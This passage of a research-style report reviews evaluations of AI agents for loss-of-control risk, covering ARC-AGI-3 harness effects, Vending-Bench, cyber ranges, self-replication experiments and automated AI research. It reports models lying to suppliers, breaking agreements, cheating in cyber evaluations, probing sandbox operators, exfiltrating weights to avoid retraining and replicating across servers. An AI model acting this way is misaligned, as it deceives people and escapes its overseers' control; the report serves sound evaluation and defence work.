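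| Overreach during ordinary work | To find a way round an obstacle | Rarely | Rarely |

Whether an agent could persist after people discover it depends only on its ability to respond to countermeasures, such as changing passwords, closing accounts and disconnecting machines. An agent that cannot respond to these loses its access, however well it coped before.

### Unfamiliar environments: ARC-AGI-3

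The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small computer games. At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key, undoing its last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the first level is easy so that players can learn the basics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

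The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the median successful person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the human baseline earns a small bonus, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

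Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level. An agent takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and 40 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 32%

even though it finished four levels out of five. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on unpublished games.

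The difference comes from the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, and mainly from how much information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries only the notes it writes for itself from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

OpenAI had already found this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher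 scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support this finding. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

The 62.7% is fairer for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The 99.9% is more informative for a threat model, since anyone serious about making an agent succeed will give it the best memory available. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other exaggerates the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

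General memory features also differ from harnesses written specifically for these games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The improvement mostly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so unfamiliar rules alone no longer stop the best agents. But the rules in these games stay the same, and nothing moves until the agent acts. In one game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a small program to predict them when ARC Prize let it write code. A player who has found the fixed rule a patrol follows can keep predicting it, but a human guard changes his round after discovering a forced window.

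### Errors and setbacks: a year of running a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. By design, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier goes out of business, other suppliers try to cheat the agent, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance.

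In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones:

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

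Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Astra made about a quarter of that. But an agent that has to pay for its own computers only needs to earn more than it costs to run. Astra's simulated year cost $810 in model fees, and its simulated profit was more than 18 times that, though real customers and suppliers would probably be less accommodating.

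The bank balance is a rough measure of recovery because it also depends on haggling and pricing. Andon Labs found that the most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought at good prices. An agent that recovers well but haggles badly could end with the same balance as one that does the opposite. Counting the days from a supplier's bankruptcy until the machine is next full would isolate recovery better. The averages also come from only a few runs. Claude Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5 is $1,947, less than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

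新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, describes a later result in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right to be suspicious, because the designers had planned the setbacks. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicion may not have caused the poor result, but its caution in what it believed was an exam is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

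### Opponents who respond

Andon Labs also runs an arena in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location. Inc. Russia describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Over the whole series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

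Agents can anticipate and respond to a rival's moves in a simple market. They can also exploit what the other side doesn't know. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when it had just paid $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented price. In four arena games among the September models, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, which was 27% less than it made without competitors.

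Attacks on computer networks match the threat models more closely than competition between vending machines does, because a security team can cut off an agent's access, while a competing machine can take its customers but can't shut it out. Testers run these attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out an attack of many steps. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven models on two ranges in early 2026. That spring, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks in full.

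Finishing such an attack shows that an agent can use what it learned at one step in the next and keep going over a long sequence. It is evidence of adaptation to an opponent only if someone changed the network's defences during the attack. AISI describes the ranges as complex environments for extended attack sequences, which does not establish whether anyone did. The result therefore weakens the argument that agents could not get through a network when nobody opposes them, but it should not count as evidence that an agent could stay there after the owners had found it.

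AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed which tasks agents could solve, so a low score may reflect a low limit. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how an agent completed an attack before crediting it with the skill.

In another experiment, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Learning who runs a system is a first step towards modelling an opponent, but an agent would need to do much more to outlast one.

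### Checkable work and strategic judgement

In its assessment of agents inside AI companies in early 2026, METR compared technical skill with the ability to deal with opponents. Where progress is easy to verify, as in finding vulnerabilities or rewriting an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were clearly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

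Training is a likely explanation for this gap. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate work in fields that the underlying model knows well and that give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. An automatic marker can check whether a rewritten program produces the same output as the original, so a model can practise that task. It is much harder to build a marker that can tell whether a security team would have become suspicious. Companies could partly solve this by training agents against AI defenders and counting each detection as a loss. The gap may therefore close quickly, because companies that sell security testing have a reason to close it.

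Later models have probably not closed the gap in judgement. In METR's November update, models still produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations. Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, shows a similar pattern in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But the system card also reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations.

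There is less evidence about the other two weaknesses. In the arena's price war, agents showed some ability to model a rival, but undercutting by a cent is an old and simple move. None of these results measures how well newer agents hide from someone who is looking for them. Agents have improved so quickly at checkable work that the gap could have widened even if their stealth also improved.

### Designing a test with a defender

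A test of whether an agent can persist needs defenders who choose their responses rather than follow a script, because an agent can learn a script just as Astra learned the patrols. They could be people or other AI agents, as long as they can close accounts, change passwords and cut connections in response to what they see.

Testers should also run the same task without a defender. Suppose an agent keeps its access to the end in 18 of 20 undefended runs, but in only 3 of 20 against a team trying to remove it. The comparison shows that the defenders removed the agent in most runs where it would otherwise have stayed. From the undefended runs alone, testers might wrongly conclude that the agent is very hard to remove.

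Stealth and persistence also need separate measurements. In one version of the test, the defenders have to discover the agent. In another, the testers tell them at the start which machine it is on and measure how long it keeps any access. An agent might do well in the first version and lose all access within minutes in the second. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to spend money on detection or on faster ways to shut systems down.

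The agent also needs good memory, ample computing power and an explicit instruction to keep its access, or a low score may only show that the testers held it back. Making the test realistic is harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. An agent that thinks its opponents are part of a test may act differently towards them, as Fable 5.2 perhaps did with its suppliers.

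### What the scores can rule out

ARC-AGI-3 bears on the steps at which an agent meets a system it has never seen, such as a victim's network or a new cloud provider. Most of the threat models require those steps, though a person who knows the system can help with them. In March 2026, a score of 0.5% could have supported an inability argument, which would have held for six months. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much the scaffold can lower a score. A high score removes the inability argument but is no evidence that the agent could deal with a system whose owners fight back.

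The vending machine test bears on the step in which copies of an agent raise money over months. An agent that loses money in the test could still be harmful, because someone else could fund it. An agent that makes a profit has shown, at least in simulation, that it can keep a long project going through ordinary setbacks.

A test with active defenders would measure how well an agent survives people's attempts to remove a rogue deployment or shut down replicating copies. This ability matters only if somebody notices the agent and acts. A low score would support the claim that discovery is enough to end the threat, but only for defenders at least as good as those in the test. A team of specialists in a laboratory may remove an agent that a small hosting company could not. A high score would mean that a company can no longer count on removing an agent after finding it, and has to prevent the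 rogue deployment from starting.

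## Self-replication and the acquisition of resources

Removing an agent from one machine does not stop it if copies are running elsewhere. Defenders would have to find and disable every copy, and the copies might be on computers owned by different companies in different countries. Researchers therefore test agents for autonomous replication, which involves obtaining computers, copying themselves onto them and keeping the copies running without human help.

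Copying a file falls far short of self-replication. If an agent copies a model's weights to a second disk, the copied weights don't run until someone installs them. A backup on request can produce a running copy, but the administrator who asked for it chose the server, pays for it and can delete the copy. Coding agents also start sub-agents, helpers that each take on part of a job. Sub-agents do run, but usually on the same company's account, and they stop when the company closes it.

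Definitions of self-replication differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires a complete working replica on other machines, with weights, application code and supporting software, set up without human supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal rules on agents, also counts a sub-agent with a different function as a replica. This broader definition makes sense for liability, since whoever deploys an agent should also be responsible for its helpers. It is too broad for a test of loss of control, because an office agent that starts ten helpers would count as having replicated ten times.

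The UK AI Security Institute's description of self-replication adds the condition that models create new copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. Its tests, however, measure whether agents can do the work involved when assigned the task, so a high score doesn't show that they would do it unprompted, as the description requires.

### Four stages

| Stage | What has to happen | When the agent need not do it |
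|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | The agent gets a copy of a model's weights | The developer has published them |
| Obtaining money and computers | The agent rents or seizes machines powerful enough to run the model | A human operator or accomplice supplies them |
| Installing a copy | Weights, scaffold and supporting software work together on the new machine | Someone has prepared the machine |
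| Keeping it running | The copy survives crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it | A human operator maintains it |

Uuk and colleagues use a coarser division into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to its new environment.

The second stage costs money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Palisade, puts processor rental for one mid-sized open-weight model at $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. Two smaller models need $24 to $48 a day. In Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-6 Astra's vending machine made a profit of about $41 a day. That would cover the cheaper server at most of those prices, but the models that fit on such a server are much weaker than Astra and would probably earn less.

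### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

RepliBench has 20 tasks, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

The best models still did better at the early stages than the late ones, and the institute judged them unlikely to replicate in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate, or that it would try.

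A single percentage for the whole benchmark conceals this difference between the stages. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at obtaining weights, 90% at obtaining computers, 20% at installing a copy and 10% at keeping it running. These are invented rates, each measured among attempts that completed the previous stage. The average is 52.5%, but the chance of completing the chain is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6%

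An agent with a 60% success rate at each of the four stages has a slightly higher average, but its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%, which is eight times as high. The chance of completing a chain depends far more on the weakest stages than on the average.

Repeated attempts raise both figures. With ten independent attempts at the whole chain, the second agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, while the first agent reaches only 15%. The first agent would do better to repeat single stages without losing its earlier progress. With up to ten independent tries at each of the first three stages, it would have a running copy 89% of the time. But it would keep that copy going only one time in ten, for an overall chance of 9%. It usually can't retry the last stage, because a copy that fails there has lost its computer.

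As with METR's software tasks, repeated attempts are seldom fully independent. Suppose the 13% means that the agent always succeeds with 13 in every 100 hosting companies and never with the other 87. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen company leave the agent's chance of success at 13%, while ten attempts at companies picked at random bring it back to about 75%. Retrying helps an agent that can change the circumstances, but it helps much less if every provider uses the same identity check, the model makes the same mistake each time, or providers warn each other after the first attempt.

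### Experiments with whole chains

Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 and 2025 that agents had copied themselves. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades replication and persistence by level, cites these reports on attempted replication, shutdown avoidance and chains of copies. Air and colleagues write that in the 2025 work, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded 70% of the time.

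The main objection is that the agent started with direct access to the target computer, and anyone can download its weights. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could install a working copy, but gave little evidence about whether it could have obtained the computer. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because Pan's results conflict with RepliBench's. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

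In the Palisade experiments, published in May 2026, researchers instructed each agent to break into a target server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model behind the agent | Weights it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
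| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed another developer's model. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures skill at breaking into computers and installing software. To replicate itself, a rogue Claude would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic.

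As with the invented rates, the larger Qwen model's average success rate per step was much higher than its success rate over the whole chain. It averaged 85% on each of nine steps, but only 19% of runs reached the end. The biggest loss came when the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a sub-agent to do the copying, which half of the runs that got that far failed to do. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that point to full memory or file transfers that timed out. A better scaffold could fix both problems, so the 19% is a poor basis for arguing that the model is unable to replicate itself.

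The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers could measure the later rates because they saved successful copies and started many new runs from them. With only one attempt at each copy, all three would succeed about once in a thousand times.

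The targets were easy because the researchers had told the agent which ones to attack, given each a simple weakness, and left out the defences a company would normally have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

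The second objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the machines a copy would need, because companies that own powerful processors routinely move large models around. However, there are few such machines, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

Compared with the institute's 2025 results, these experiments suggest the best agents have become much better at installing a copy. The experiments did not test whether a copy could keep running while someone tried to remove it. If the installation rate in the first invented example rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of completing the chain would rise only from 1.6% to 6.5%, because the last stage would still succeed one time in ten.

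### Growth, and smaller machines

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade extrapolated its measured rates without limit. In the simulation, an agent based on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the laboratory and presents the result as an upper limit.

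Whether the population grows depends on how many new copies each copy sets up before someone removes it. If the average is 0.8, 100 copies lead to 80, then 64, and eventually none. If it is 1.2, 100 copies lead to 120, then 144, and the population keeps growing. A test that reports only the success rate of a single copy can't distinguish these cases. It would also have to measure how long copies last and how many attempts each one makes.

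In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether copies of a model could run on cheap household devices rather than in a datacenter. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

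GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed a simplified version of the chain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were far too small for it, and it installed a model with 8 billion parameters on them instead.

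So none of the models that can complete the chain fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They would still be slow. Fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. At three days per doubling, reaching 13,000 copies would take about six weeks, which gives defenders more time. But owners rarely check whether a television box is running unauthorized software.

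### Ability and attempts

In all of these experiments, a person told the agent to copy a model. As of its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts, even though the success rates it measured had risen more than tenfold.

An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, shows that a model's attempts to copy itself can become much more or less frequent while its ability to do so stays much the same. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Other experiments test whether models copy themselves to avoid a shutdown.

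Some tests of propensity give the agent an ordinary reason to make copies. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent has to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it to free resources. An agent that starts another copy may simply be doing its assigned task. The test is more informative if the instructions forbid new copies or limit resources, because violating either restriction is then overreach.

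Refusals are also inconclusive. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of Palisade's 82 requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40. A refusal shows that the model would not follow that instruction, which matters when a criminal gives it, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do on its own initiative. Refusals matter little for open-weight models, since users can remove them by further training.

### Replication in the threat models

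Replication tests bear most directly on the first four steps of autonomous replication outside a company. They also bear on cyberattacks, because an attacker could release an agent that spreads from victim to victim. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider criminals with such agents a bigger concern than an AI system acting by itself. A rogue deployment inside an AI company needs less ability to replicate, because the weights and computers are already there. Neither AI research that outruns oversight nor overreach during ordinary work requires replication.

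Replication outside a company requires all four stages, but the agent doesn't have to perform each one itself. It can skip the first if the weights are public. In some Palisade runs, agents downloaded the published weights instead of copying them from the machine they were on. Skipping a stage matters more when the stage is hard. In the invented example, removing a stage with a 90% success rate raises the chance of completing the chain only from 1.6% to 1.8%. But if a company guards its weights so well that an agent has a 1% chance of taking them, publishing those weights makes the agent a hundred times as likely to complete the chain.

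A low score on keeping copies running best supports an inability argument, because a person can provide weights or a server once, but keeping copies running takes continual work. The test must include active defenders. A low score on obtaining weights doesn't support an inability argument for models that anyone can download.

A high score on every stage would show that an agent could replicate if told to, under conditions like those in the test. It would not show whether the agent would try without being told, or whether its copies could gather enough resources to do serious harm. Sourbut points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

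If a developer can no longer argue that a closed model is unable to replicate itself, the developer can still rely on training the model not to replicate and on monitoring it. Once the weights are public, anyone can undo that training and run the model without monitoring. The remaining obstacles are the agent's own limits and the defences of whoever owns the computers it would use, so developers need good tests of replication before they publish a model's weights.

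## Automating AI research

An agent that can do AI research could help improve every other ability that testers measure. If a company's agents find a better way to train models, the next model may complete longer tasks, adapt better and replicate more reliably. Test results for the old model would then go out of date sooner. The agents would also take over work that people do now, leaving fewer people who understand how the company built its latest model. Testers therefore examine research ability separately, even though it involves the same long technical work that METR's time horizon measures.

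The argument that automated research could lead to a loss of control has four premises:

1. Agents can do the work of AI research.
2. Their work speeds up progress in AI.
3. The speed-up feeds on itself, because better models do better research.
4. Human oversight falls behind.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. Agents might do most of the work at a company without speeding up its progress much, if that progress depends on how many chips the company owns. Or progress might double in speed once and then stay at that speed. Oversight can also fall behind without a feedback loop, if one large speed-up leaves reviewers with half as much time for each model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before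 it is fully automated. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

### Doing the work

RE-Bench, the seven machine learning problems in METR's time-horizon suite, was an early attempt to compare agents directly with human experts under time limits. The result can depend on the time limit. After two hours, an agent that has made twenty quick attempts may be ahead of an expert who is still reading the code, but it may be behind her by the end of the day.

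Agents have since become very good at problems of this kind. According to a summary of recent system cards in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and doesn't represent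 a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speed-up, though Anthropic runs the test itself and doesn't report how much a person could speed up the code in a week.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents chose their own methods for studying how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

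Much research has no such score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble the kind a model for tables was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, processors for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

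Both of the agents' manuscripts were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete manuscripts. The researchers fixed one fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

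The agents showed poor judgement. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. One human reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and left more than half their model budgets unspent.

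When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, most of the same failures recurred, so a poor scaffold probably does not explain them. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

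Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked models to suggest a better next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models can often correct a researcher who has gone wrong, which is easier than directing a project for six days.

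The evidence that agents can do the work is therefore strong for engineering and for problems with a clear score, but weak for open-ended questions. How much that weakness matters depends on what drives progress in AI. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

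### From work done to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, of which 32 go into writing code and running experiments and eight into deciding what to try and checking the results. If agents make the 32 hours of work ten times faster, it takes 3.2 hours. The eight hours stay as they are, so the project takes 11.2 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

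speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer gets when one of its parts speeds up. Even infinitely fast agents could make this project only five times faster. Deciding and checking now take up 71% of the time, so the next improvement has to come from shortening them. Doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speed-up to only 4.2 times, while halving the eight hours spent deciding and checking would raise it to 5.6 times.

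The share of code that agents write is an even worse measure of how much they speed up research, because writing code is only part of the work. If writing code took up 30% of a project and agents wrote 80% of the code ten times faster, the project would finish about 1.3 times as fast. The figures that AI companies publish about their own research need to be converted into speed-ups in this way, but most are published without the data needed to do it.

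| Figure, as the company reports it | What it counts | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Lines of code | Writing code is only part of research |
| Anthropic: engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code | Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Anthropic: staff produce 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | Median estimate of 130 employees | People estimate such gains poorly |
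| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Work that Claude mostly completes under supervision | The work may not have become faster |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (August 2026) | Time that agents spend running | Some of that time produces nothing useful |

The 26% comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Anthropic derives the index from internal records such as Slack messages and found no area of work at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now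 leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A system that needs such help can still be useful, but the supervisor's time limits how many one person can oversee. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

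None of these figures measures how fast AI progresses. OpenAI expects the overall pace to rise less than its figures on code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Surveys come closer to measuring a speed-up, but their results vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Anthropic believes its true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an influential 2025 study that found AI had slowed engineers down.

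Even a clear rise in the pace of progress would be hard to attribute to AI, because other inputs to research are growing too. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show the staff of leading AI companies growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips growing 3.3-fold. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025. A company could separate these causes by randomly assigning different models to teams with equal computing power and comparing their progress. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports a real speed-up of individual tasks but leaves open how much faster AI research as a whole has become.

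### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design still more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can run through a whole research organisation of people, agents, automatic tests and computers, as well as through a program rewriting its own code, which is how people often picture it. The defining feature is that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next, and a rising share of AI in the work does not establish that this is happening.

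Cunningham and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Their estimate proceeds as follows.

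1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled every year. So has research effort, which combines staff and computers. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1, so effort must grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress steady.
2. **Capability gained from efficiency.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Data on past models imply a value of about 6.5, so each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
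3. **The threshold.** For the product to exceed one, the remaining quantity must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.
4. **The actual gain.** Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff really have become four times as productive since then, that is about 9% per point.

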